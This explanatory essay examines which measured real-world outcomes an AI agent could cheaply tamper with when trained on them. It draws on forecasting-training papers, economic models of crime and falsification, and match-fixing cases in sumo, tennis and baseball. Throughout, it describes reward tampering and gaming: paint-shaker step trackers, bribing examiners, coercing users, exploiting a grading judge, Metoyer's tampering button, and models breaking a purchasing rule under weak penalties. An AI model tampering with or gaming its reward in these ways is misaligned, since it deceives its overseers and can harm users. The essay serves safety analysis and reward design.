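# Which real-world outcomes an AI agent could cheaply tamper with, and which are safe to reward

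## Rewarding AI agents on measured results

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions like searching the web, running code, sending messages and placing orders. Developers train agents by scoring what they do. For several years the scores came mainly from people's opinions of an agent's output, or from tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Some developers now score agents on real-world results, including whether a forecast came true, how many people clicked on an advertisement, and whether a programmer kept the agent's code. These scores need not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's work, but they do depend on a number that an instrument produced and an organisation recorded. An agent can raise that number by doing the work or by tampering with the event, the instrument or the record.

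The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares it to operant conditioning in psychology. The procedure has no information about why a reward was high, so if an agent happens to find a way to get the reward without doing the work, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce doing the work.

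### The case for grounded rewards

The best-known argument for rewarding agents on real results is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an agent's proposal is good before anyone has seen what it leads to. An agent trained this way cannot get far beyond its judges, because it earns nothing for a strategy they fail to appreciate. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which arise from the environment itself. A person can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, whereas an expert who marks only the recipe is prejudging.

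Silver and Sutton list more than twenty measurements that could serve as rewards, including profit, sales, income, stocks, exam results, likes, visits, crop yields, energy consumption, and measures of health and climate. A fitness assistant's reward might come from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, a language tutor's from the user's Spanish exam results, and a research agent's from carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton don't distinguish numbers that one person could inflate in an afternoon from those that many separate stations measure.

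Investors have backed the idea. Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

More modest versions are already in commercial use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write advertisements, with rewards based on past click-through rates. Meta collected pairs of ads that differed only in their text, trained a scoring model to tell which text had drawn more clicks, and then trained the language model to write text that scored highly. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had the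 new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had its predecessor. Clicks stood in for purchases, which are what advertisers want but are too rare to give a steady signal. The software company Cursor goes further by training its coding agent on the behaviour of live users, such as whether they keep its edits. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* warns that cheating for reward is "especially acute" in this setting, where the model optimises against the company's whole production system.

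### FutureWorld, step by step

Forecasting offers the clearest examples of grounded rewards, partly because prediction markets supply so many questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to how a stated event is recorded. If a contract pays a dollar when the event happens and trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30%. A contract's settlement is the moment its result becomes final and the rule that makes it final.

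*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents on forecasts of the next day's events. Each day the system gathers about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 that cover a reasonable spread of subjects. The paper's sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on April 18.

At 20:00 the agent receives the questions. For each one, it must search the web at least once and then state a probability. The system stores everything the agent did. At 20:30 the next evening, small programs, each written for a particular source, fetch the results. Over five days of observation, about 36% of the results were not yet available at that hour, and the system discarded those questions. For the rest, it calculates the reward, attaches it to the stored attempt, and updates the model. Han and colleagues ran this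 loop for eight days on three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the stated probabilities came closer to the real frequencies.

The reward is the squared error with a minus sign. Write *p* for the agent's probability, and *z* for the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

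reward = −(*p* − *z*)²

An agent that answers 0.7 gets −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is *q*. The average reward then works out at

−(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)

The agent controls *p*, and its best choice is the honest answer, *p* = *q*, which is why forecasters like this rule. The other part, *q*(1 − *q*), is the penalty for the event's own uncertainty, which no amount of research removes. For an even chance, it is 0.25. But an agent that could decide the event's outcome would eliminate this penalty by making *q* equal to 1 or 0. The rule therefore protects against an agent that misstates its beliefs but not against one that interferes with the event.

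The FutureWorld agents could not tamper with outcomes, since their only tool was a search engine. But the design leaves about a day after the forecast is fixed in which the result could still change. Other forecasting projects avoid this interval by training on questions that have already settled. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) and *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) both did this with the same squared-error reward, the latter using 2,113 old questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An agent can't change a settled result, but it could look up the answer, so Afifi and colleagues put three layers of filtering between the agent and the web. Live questions remove that problem, because there is no answer to find yet, but they make tampering possible.

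### The measurement chain

Between the weather in Dallas and the agent's reward lie several steps, and someone can interfere at each. In general form the measurement chain is:

**event → instrument → record → reward**

Polymarket ran a contract on the same Dallas question for April 17, one day earlier than FutureWorld's sample. Its rules, reproduced in Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Dallas be between 84-85°F on April 17?*, specify each link. The event is the day's highest temperature at Dallas Love Field, one of the city's airports. The instrument is the weather station there, and the record is a page on the website Weather Underground. 379 traders staked real money on the contract, and its trading volume was $13,284.

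Ten days later, the brokerage Robinhood offered a contract on the Dallas high that used a different station, at Dallas Fort Worth International (*Dallas Daily Temperature High April 27 2026*). By August, Polymarket had added a clause, copied in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Dallas on August 6?*, that the table of daily observations decides the result if two tables on the Weather Underground page differ, presumably because they sometimes can. A bet on how hot Dallas was therefore depends on what one table shows for one station, and someone who wants a particular result needs to change only that figure.

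Someone can tamper with a measured result by changing the event itself, the instrument that measures it, or the record of the measurement. Some events are too large to change, such as the temperature of a city, but a tennis player can lose a set for money, and every camera and scoreboard will record the loss correctly. Someone can tamper with an instrument by warming a thermometer, as in the Paris case described later. Someone can tamper with the record by changing the published figure or pressuring the person who publishes it. An agent that edits a score stored on its developer's own computers is also tampering with the record, at the last step before the reward.

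FutureWorld drops a question from training if its result arrives late, so an agent that expected a bad score would gain just by delaying the page's update until the next morning.

### Gaming and tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as an agent improperly influencing the process that produces its reward. The paper distinguishes this from gaming, where the agent scores well by exploiting what the measure leaves out, without interfering with the measurement itself.

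*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard example of gaming, a boat-racing agent that found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets for points. The game counted the points correctly, but the agent lost every race. Forecasting agents can likewise earn a high reward without forecasting, by copying the market price. When Afifi and colleagues let their agents see the price, every agent moved its forecasts towards it, and scores improved considerably. The price on its own had an average squared error of 0.189. Their trained agent, working from evidence alone, had an error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. Afifi and colleagues therefore hid the price, whereas FutureWorld lets its agents see the markets.

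In the 2021 paper, an agent can tamper with its reward by changing the program that computes it or by feeding that program false information. Most of the paper's examples are hypothetical. In one, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another, a robot rewarded for collecting diamonds tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera. Everitt and his co-authors concede that feeding the program false information is also a form of gaming, so even in their paper the line between tampering and gaming is not perfectly sharp.

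A fixed match fits neither of those two forms. The player really lost, the umpire called the score correctly, and the reward program read a true record. Under the 2021 definition, this would count as gaming, if anything. The cases that follow need a wider definition, in which tampering means raising a reward by corrupting the event, the instrument or the record instead of achieving what the reward was meant to track. The definition includes the event because someone who has bet on the match can get the same payment by bribing the player or by altering the results page, and the cheaper method is the one to worry about.

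Under this definition, whether an action is tampering depends on the purpose of the reward. An agent rewarded for a shop's sales does its job by increasing them, but an agent rewarded for forecasting those sales tampers if it places a few orders to make its forecast come true. Similarly, for Meta's advertisements, writing text that attracts clicks from people who will never buy anything is gaming, while paying people to click would be tampering.

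### Byrnes's objection

If agents can corrupt measured results, they may tamper with the signals that Silver and Sutton propose as rewards. Byrnes (2025) raised this objection within weeks of their paper, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to want what its designers intended, and Byrnes, who works on that problem for reinforcement learning agents, used the paper's own examples. An agent rewarded for the user's step count can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It can also force the user to exercise on pain of death, in which case the steps are real and the tracker is accurate. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam score can bribe or threaten the examiner.

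Silver and Sutton had anticipated part of this. In their sketch, a neural network combines many signals into a reward according to the user's goal, and the user's reactions then adjust the combination. The system optimises grounded signals at the lower level and the user's satisfaction at the upper one. They use the thought experiment of a machine that is told to make paperclips and consumes the planet to do it. With an adjustable reward, they argue, signs of human concern would change the goal long before that. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other when they notice somebody gaming those targets, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

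Byrnes replies that satisfaction is one more measured signal, so an agent can force or manipulate the user into giving it. He adds that if every available combination of signals rewards something dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them won't help. He accepts that trial and error works for now, with developers seeing an agent misbehave, switching it off, and fixing the reward. He expects this to fail once agents can plan around the correction.

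The adjustable reward can also fail with a less capable agent, because users can only react to what they notice. Users who were forced to exercise would complain the same day. But a user who never checks where the tracker has been might be pleased with a step count that rose because of a paint shaker, and a user might not discover that somebody bought their pass in Spanish until they tried to hold a conversation. Feedback therefore works better against failures that people feel than against successful tampering, which mostly produces results that look good.

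The differences between signals matter a great deal for the agents companies are training now, though they would hardly matter for the agent in Byrnes's argument, which is powerful enough to corrupt any signal it likes. Fooling a tracker with a paint shaker takes a few minutes alone with the device. A bribe takes money and a willing examiner, who may talk. Changing the world's carbon dioxide figures would mean interfering with many stations and influencing the people who compare their readings. Tampering is attractive only when the gain outweighs the effort, money and risk. People have long corrupted matches, thermometers, interest rates, school tests and company accounts, and have left evidence of what it took and how they got caught. That evidence can help estimate how hard it is to tamper with each kind of outcome.

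## When tampering pays: the costs to count

Someone who fixes a tennis match or warms a thermometer to falsify its reading expects to gain more than they lose. Economists have studied that expectation since the 1960s, first for crime in general and later for false records. Most of the terms for comparing kinds of tampering come from their work, though some of those terms change when the tamperer is a trained AI agent.

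### Crime as a choice

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker told an interviewer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that he had made this calculation himself. He was late to examine a student at Columbia University, and could either park illegally or pay for a car park a couple of blocks away. He weighed his chances of getting caught against the fee and the longer walk.

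Suppose an offence brings in *Y*, the punishment is equivalent to losing *f*, and the chance of conviction is *c*. Write *U* for the value a person places on a given sum. The offence is then worth, on average:

*c* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *c*) × *U*(*Y*)

In Becker's account, people turn to crime because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, even if their basic motives are the same. Better pay for lawful work therefore reduces crime even if policing doesn't change, because it gives offenders a better alternative.

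Society can deter crime by catching more offenders or by punishing them harder. For an offender indifferent to risk, only the chance of punishment multiplied by its size matters, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters as well as a 50% chance of losing $200. Becker showed that if all offenders were like this, society would do best to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously, because police and courts are expensive. He didn't think real offenders were indifferent to risk. Experienced judges held that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment, which in his model implies that offenders enjoy risk.

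### Falsifying a result at a cost

*Optimal contracts under costly state falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) comes closer to the problem of measured results. It studies contracts that depend on a public result which one side can falsify at a cost. That side dislikes risk and has an uncertain income, and the other side doesn't mind risk and can insure that income. For example, a farmer might hand over part of each harvest in return for protection against bad years. The farmer can make a good harvest look poor by hiding grain, but hiding it takes effort.

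Lacker and Weinberg found the best contract that gives the farmer no reason to hide any of his harvest. For a broad class of hiding costs, the farmer's payment is the same across all the poor results, then rises with the harvest by less than a dollar for each extra dollar. The contract can't take more of an extra dollar than the farmer would spend to hide it. If hiding a dollar's worth of grain costs 40 cents, the farmer loses 10 cents by hiding it when the contract takes 30 cents of each extra dollar, but gains 10 cents when it takes 50. An agent rewarded for high results would overstate them instead, but the same limit applies, and it is one reason to give less weight to a measure that is easy to fake.

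In later models, the burden of falsifying depends on who does it. In *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), it varies with a person's skill at gaming and discomfort with lying, as well as their true score. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), by Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, adds the burden of keeping up a pretence. It models a government that pays people to make greener choices, such as taking the bus, and pays more to those who need more persuading. In earlier models, people could simply claim to be hard to persuade. Here the government judges people by what they have done, so someone who likes the bus has to keep driving to qualify for the larger payment. Araldo and colleagues find that this limits how much people can gain from manipulation, and that the limit falls as the different types of people become harder to tell apart.

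### A rule for comparing tampering with honest work

These ideas fit into one rule, which is a synthesis and appears in none of the papers. Tampering pays when:

***pR* − *K* − *dL* > *hR* − *H***

*R* is the reward, and *p* is now the chance that tampering secures it. *K* is the outlay, including effort and bribes. *d* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is the resulting loss, including any reward the tamperer has to give back. The tampering cost is therefore *K* + *dL*, the outlay plus the expected loss from getting caught. For honest work, *h* is the chance that it earns the reward, and *H* is the cost of trying.

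Suppose the reward is worth 10. Tampering subtracts 2 from the agent's total, works nine times in ten, and carries a 30% chance of losing 10. Honest work subtracts only 1 but succeeds one time in five. On average, tampering yields 0.9 × 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and honest work yields 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The table shows what happens when only one number changes.

| Change | Tampering yields | Honest work yields |
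|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of getting caught rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Outlay rises from 2 to 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of honest success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Reward falls from 10 to 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reward rises from 10 to 100 | 85 | 19 |

Honest work pays as much as tampering when the chance of getting caught reaches 60%, when the outlay on tampering reaches 5, or when the chance of honest success reaches 50%. A designer can therefore remove the incentive to tamper by making the task easier, even if the instrument and the record stay as vulnerable as before. This fits later evidence that agents cheat most on the hardest tasks.

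The last two rows show the effect of the stake, meaning how much depends on a single recorded result. Collecting the terms in *R* gives:

(*p* − *h*)*R* > *K* + *dL* − *H*

In the example, tampering becomes the agent's better option once the reward exceeds about 5.7, so the same thermometer could be safe to use for a small bet and unsafe for a large one.

The rule uses averages, whereas Becker's formula allows for people who fear or enjoy risk. It leaves out the option of doing nothing, which is best when both sides are negative. It also treats tampering and honest work as alternatives, although an agent may be able to do both. Estimating *d* from past cases is hard because they don't include undiscovered tampering.

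### When the tamperer is a trained agent

Training pushes an agent towards whichever option earns more reward, so the rule matters even if the agent never does this arithmetic. But consequences influence training only if they enter the reward, and most of the consequences that deter people don't.

If an agent bribes an umpire with its developer's money, the bribe doesn't lower the agent's reward unless the reward program subtracts it. The losses of people who bet honestly on the match don't lower the reward either. A human offender pays for his own bribes, but he too ignores much of the harm he does to others, which is why Becker compares crime to pollution and other activities that harm outsiders.

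If *K*, *L* and *H* are all missing from the reward, the rule becomes *p* > *h*. Training then favours tampering whenever it succeeds more often than honest work, as it does in the example, by 9 to 2. Tripling the outlay or doubling the chance of getting caught would not change that comparison. A high outlay can still protect a measure if the agent can't raise the money, because the tampering then fails, which lowers *p*.

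Prison can't deter an agent in training. Becker measures the cost of a sentence as the earnings a prisoner loses plus the value of lost freedom and consumption, and the agent has none of these to lose. The developer's nearest equivalent is a lower score. Just cancelling the reward when a monitor catches the agent is a weak penalty. In the example, if the monitor catches 30% of attempts, tampering still earns an average of 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, against 2 for honest work. The monitor would have to catch about 78% of attempts before honest work did better. Taking away extra points for each offence would restore the missing *L*.

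Developers also can't rely on Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous punishments. A 0.03% chance of losing 10,000 points carries the same average loss as the 30% chance of losing 10. But an agent that learns only from experience would tamper successfully about 3,000 times, on average, before its first penalty, and by then the habit could be well established.

Agents built on language models can also respond to penalties they have only read about, though not always as Becker's account predicts. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models buy toner cartridges for a simulated company. A state regulation required buying from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement but mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve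 models obeyed every time. Adding an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine lowered compliance in seven models, from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash, although the penalty should, if anything, have strengthened their reasons to obey. A likely audit with a $7,200 fine brought Gemini back to 100%.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw the fine as a price. With 25 trials per condition, some of the smaller drops may be noise. The models also broke a purchasing rule without tampering with any measurement, and the company would have paid the fine. Still, telling an agent about weak enforcement may be worse than telling it nothing. In 96% of the violations, though, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so someone reading it would have had a good chance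 of noticing the problem.

The chance of detection also depends on how many copies of an agent are running. A person who bribes an umpire risks one career, while a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent with the same habits. If 256 copies tamper and each has an independent 1% chance of getting caught, there is a 92% chance that at least one is caught. Catching one helps the developer if they then check the whole batch. If they penalise only the copy that got caught, the other 255 keep their rewards.

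Repetition can also favour honest work. Suppose all the costs in the example count, and the agent may keep trying until it earns the reward once. Honest work then takes five attempts on average and costs 5 in total. Tampering costs 5 per attempt, including the expected loss, or about 5.6 per success. Honest work costs slightly less, so allowing retries could remove the incentive to tamper without changing the measurement.

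### Exploits have to turn up first

Training can reinforce only what an agent does, so the agent must first find any exploit it wasn't taught, either by chance or by planning. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how much this matters by training a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Some such judges will mark a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

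For each of 14 kinds of trick, Lyu and colleagues estimated how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Each training step had 256 attempts, so a trick that the model produced 4% of the time and the judge accepted 60% of the time would earn about six rewards per step. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest expected number of rewards. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this first trick in only six of those runs, and the rate at which the model produced each trick predicted it in two.

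The model hardly ever tried these tricks on its own. They made up 19 of its first 174,760 answers, and control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in an earlier stage of training before they could study them.

This suggests that an agent learning by trial and error is much more likely to discover a one-step exploit than a scheme with many stages. It might by chance press a button that resets a counter, but it would almost never happen to find an umpire, agree a price and pay him. An agent built on a language model is more likely to find such a scheme, because it has read about bribery and can plan. Rarity is also weak protection once an exploit earns reward. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when exploits will appear in at least half of an agent's attempts, was motivated by the concern that training can find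 initially rare exploits and amplify them quickly.

### Metoyer's tampering button

An agent may fail to learn honest work even when it earns more reward than tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner.

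The agent also earns a "satisfaction" reward modelled on drives such as hunger. It has three needs, which grow over time. Seeing a new view relieves the first, picking up an object relieves the second, and opening or closing the door relieves the third. Each need starts at 0.5, and the total drive *D* is the sum of their squares, 0.75. At every step, the agent receives the amount by which *D* has fallen, or loses the amount by which it has risen. Over a whole episode of *T* steps, the values in between cancel out:

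(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ ≤ 0.75, where *t* = *T*

The agent can earn at most 0.75 from this reward, and designers often assume that such a cap makes a reward safe. To test this assumption, Metoyer gave the agent an extra action that set all three needs to zero. This action tampers with the record, because the reward program then counts the needs as satisfied even though the agent did nothing to satisfy them.

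An agent that only tampers can earn at most 0.75, but on each of 200 sample layouts, Metoyer found a route worth at least 1.46 that included one or two button presses and still reached the goal. The best policy therefore combined tampering with reaching the goal. Metoyer then trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the free button, 2 of 80 runs learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, with a ball behind a locked door, 0 of 20 runs learned to solve it with the button and all 20 did without it.

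Metoyer warns against concluding that the agents had learned to tamper, because their behaviour stayed close to random. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press the button on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. Even so, they collected 93% to 96% of the available satisfaction. Metoyer's untested explanation is that random presses already keep the needs low, and these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

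Next, Metoyer penalized the agent for each button press, in a setting where 1 of 20 runs had succeeded without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted only about 3 successes at 0.1. In a simplified grid small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, that policy reached the goal at every penalty and stopped pressing the button once the penalty passed about 0.011.

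The penalty of 0.01 per press was too low to discourage pressing. Agents pressed about 27 times per episode, which lost them 0.27, well below the 0.75 they could gain from satisfaction. The same number of presses at 0.1 would lose them 2.7. Metoyer tried no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so it isn't clear whether these agents needed a higher penalty than an ideal agent would. The experiment does show that the rule can be wrong about a learner. Honest work earned more at every penalty tested, yet the agents failed to learn it when tampering was lightly penalized, immediate and easy to discover by accident.

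A gridworld can show that this failure is possible, because the experimenter can prove the cap, change only the button, and repeat the run many times, but it can't show how often the failure would happen elsewhere. Metoyer tested two simple tasks and one algorithm with mostly fixed settings, and notes that a setting that encourages random behaviour could be important. The button was always within reach, and no one was watching for its use. A language model also starts out far more competent than an agent pressing keys at random, so it should find honest solutions sooner, but it may also think of more ways to tamper. The penalty of 0.1 has no meaning outside that grid. More generally, the penalty for tampering should be part of the reward itself, where training can respond to it.

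### How much tampering a designer can tolerate

With a penalty of 0.1, seven of Metoyer's 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per episode on average, and every one of them solved the task. Eliminating tampering can be unnecessary, and trying to can do more harm than it prevents. Becker made the same point about crime when he asked how many offences society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them.

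Research on falsified results supports the same conclusion. Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract may allow some falsification, but none at the very highest results. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) describes a later model by Crocker and Slemrod in which preventing all manipulation is prohibitively expensive when small lies cost little. In the paper's own model, the best contract sometimes allows manipulation even when manipulation is costly.

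*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) models a designer who sets incentives using an estimate of something private about another person, such as their preferences. The designer learns from noisy observations of the person's behaviour, and the person can act out of character to distort the estimate. A manipulation budget limits how far they can depart from their normal behaviour. A little manipulation can even help the designer, but in the worst case, once the budget is large enough to matter, the designer's losses grow roughly in proportion to it.

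But Güçlü and colleagues also construct an example in which the designer uses a poor learning rule. The true value is 1, the rule produces an average estimate of 0.462, and the other person would like the designer to believe it is 3. With a budget of 0.0003 per round, the person pushes the average estimate up to 0.476. They do this for their own benefit, but it brings the estimate closer to the true value and reduces the designer's loss.

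The benefit is small and soon disappears as the budget grows. In calculations from the paper's formula, the designer's average loss falls by about 0.3% at that budget, returns to its original level at a budget of about 0.0012, and is almost 6% above that level at a budget of 0.01. If the designer attaches a somewhat higher cost to the other person's actions, manipulation does harm from the start. The benefit also depends on a mistake that the designer could fix directly. The paper's main learning rule scales up the observations to remove the bias, which gives the designer a better estimate without manipulation.

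## Sport: fixed matches, sets and pitches

Better cameras and record-keeping don't protect against match-fixing, because it corrupts the event itself. The main protection is the price of getting an athlete to lose, which can differ greatly between a whole match and one small part of it.

### The price of a deliberate loss

Economists have modelled match-fixing as a bargain. In Preston and Szymanski's simple 2003 model, the authorities may catch a player who takes a bribe, and some players are too honest to accept one. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, describe the terms of a bargain between two wrestlers in more detail. Their reasoning also applies to a gambler who bribes a tennis player.

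Suppose an athlete has a chance *h* of winning honestly, and *V* is how much more a win is worth than a loss, counting prize money, ranking and later earnings. Losing on purpose then costs the athlete *hV* on average. With *d* again the chance of getting caught and *L* the resulting loss, the athlete gains from a bribe *B* only if:

***B* > *hV* + *dL***

A player with an even chance of winning a match worth $2,000 gives up $1,000 on average by throwing it. A 2% chance of a ban that would cost $50,000 adds another $1,000, so a fixer has to offer more than $2,000. Hori and Iwamoto also account for the risk of injury in a real bout, which slightly lowers the bribe needed to have it thrown.

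A fixer who needs several athletes has to pay each of them, and any of them might talk. Fixing is cheapest when one athlete can decide the result alone, is poorly paid, and has little to lose by fixing it. In *Say It Ain't So*, Forrest, McHale and McAuley used similar reasoning to predict which betting markets fixers would target, and their predictions fitted the cases known at the time.

The gambler also has to win more than the bribe costs, which makes favourites attractive. At fair odds, a successful $1,000 bet on an even match earns $1,000, while the same bet against a player with a 90% chance of winning earns $9,000. The favourite gives up less than twice as much by losing (0.9*V* instead of 0.5*V*), but the gambler wins nine times as much. Bag and Saha (2011), in *Match-fixing under competitive odds*, study how two competing bookmakers set their odds when a gambler might bribe a player.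 In very uneven contests the gambler always bribes the favourite, according to a summary from the National University of Singapore (2020). In close contests the bookmakers' odds make bribery unprofitable unless the gambler is very wealthy.

### Sumo and the eighth win

Sumo wrestlers can arrange a win without money by agreeing to lose a later bout in return. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, looked for such deals in more than 32,000 bouts, almost every one fought in the top ranks of Japanese sumo between January 1989 and January 2000.

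Each sumo wrestler fights 15 times in a tournament. Those who win at least eight bouts rise in the rankings, and the rest fall. An ordinary win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11, and Duggan and Levitt put the value of one place at roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins is therefore fighting for about $33,000 a year, while an opponent who already has eight is fighting for about $9,000. If the bout is even, a guaranteed win is worth about $16,500 to the first wrestler, and a guaranteed loss costs the second about $4,500. Both gain from a bribe between those figures, as long as they don't expect to get caught.

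The results suggest that many wrestlers took such deals. If all of them were equally good and fought honestly, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers who needed an eighth win won about three quarters of bouts that should have been even, an excess of about 25 percentage points. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, about 11 points on day 13 and indistinguishable from zero on day 11. If fixing explains the whole excess on the last day, about half of those bouts were fixed, because a fix turns a 50% chance of winning into a certainty.

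A wrestler who badly needs a win may also just try harder. Duggan and Levitt tested this by looking at the next meetings between the same two wrestlers. Wrestlers who had won the bout they needed had a win rate about 10 points lower in the next meeting than in their surrounding bouts against that opponent, and their results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Those who had needed the win and lost showed no such dip. This pattern fits a returned favour and is hard to explain by extra effort. The returned wins offset only about two thirds of the excess wins, which Duggan and Levitt consider too few to fully compensate the wrestlers who threw bouts. There were rumours of cash payments in the sport, but Duggan and Levitt had no data on them.

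Former wrestlers publicly alleged match fixing in 1996 and again in late 1999, and the excess wins disappeared in the three tournaments most exposed to the press coverage. Three tournaments are not many, but the formula predicts this result when *d* rises. The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for one of the tournament's prizes, worth $20,000 to $100,000, and so had more to lose.

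Two former wrestlers named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as honest, and the match results fit their lists. When two of the accused wrestlers met and one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. In bouts involving anyone on the honest list, the wrestler who needed the win did not win significantly more often than usual.

Hori and Iwamoto later extended the data to July 2012. The excess continued after January 2000 but was generally less than half its earlier size. The sumo association denied that fixing existed until February 2011, when text messages that police had seized during a betting investigation proved it. By then, Duggan and Levitt's statistics had been in print for more than eight years, and the sumo world had ignored them. The association punished 23 people. Hori and Iwamoto detected no fixing in the tournaments that followed, although they note that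 wrestlers may only have become better at hiding it.

Wrestlers in the lower, trainee ranks face a similar threshold at their fourth win, yet Hori and Iwamoto found no sign of fixing there in any period. Organisers mostly match trainees who have identical records, so both usually need the win equally. Trainees also have little money and seldom meet the same opponent in the next tournament. A sharp threshold therefore doesn't produce fixing unless there is also an opponent who cares less about the result and some way to compensate him.

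### Poorly paid players and smaller bets

Many lower-level tennis professionals would give up little by losing. Only 250 to 350 of the sport's 15,000 or so nominal professionals earn enough to break even, according to the Independent Review Panel, which the sport's governing bodies appointed in 2016 to investigate betting and corruption (Tennishead, *Match-fixing prevalent at low level*, 2018). The panel surveyed more than 3,200 professionals, and 464 of them, about one in seven, said they had first-hand knowledge of match-fixing, RNZ reported. Several players may know about the same fix, so this is not the share of matches that were fixed. The panel found a serious problem at the lower and middle levels and no evidence against top players, as the model would predict.

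Low pay matters only if somebody can bet on the match. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the panel wanted the International Tennis Federation to stop selling official live scores to betting companies. Live scores let bookmakers offer bets on minor matches with hardly any spectators, and on parts of a match as well as its result.

Fixing part of a match is cheaper than fixing the whole match. If two equal players meet in a best-of-three-sets match, throwing the match costs a player half of *V*. Throwing only the first set costs a quarter of *V*, because the player must then win both remaining sets and their chance of winning the match falls from 50% to 25%. Throwing a single point usually costs far less. If gamblers can bet as much on the point as on the match, the fixer can win the same amount with a much smaller bribe.

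### The baseball pitches

American bookmakers take bets on single pitches in baseball, such as how fast the next one will be or whether it will be a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter doesn't swing at). One ball rarely decides a game. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging pitches for gamblers.

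According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), Clase began agreeing pitches with gamblers in May 2023. They won about $27,000 on one pitch that month, and $38,000 and $58,000 on two in June. Ortiz allegedly joined in June 2025 and agreed to throw a ball on one pitch in each of two games. The indictment gives enough figures for those two pitches to work out what the gamblers had left:

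| Date of pitch | Alleged payments to Ortiz and Clase | Total bet | Payout | Left after stakes and payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2025 | $5,000 each | $13,000 | $26,000 | $3,000 |
| June 27, 2025 | $7,000 each | $18,000 | $37,000 | $5,000 |

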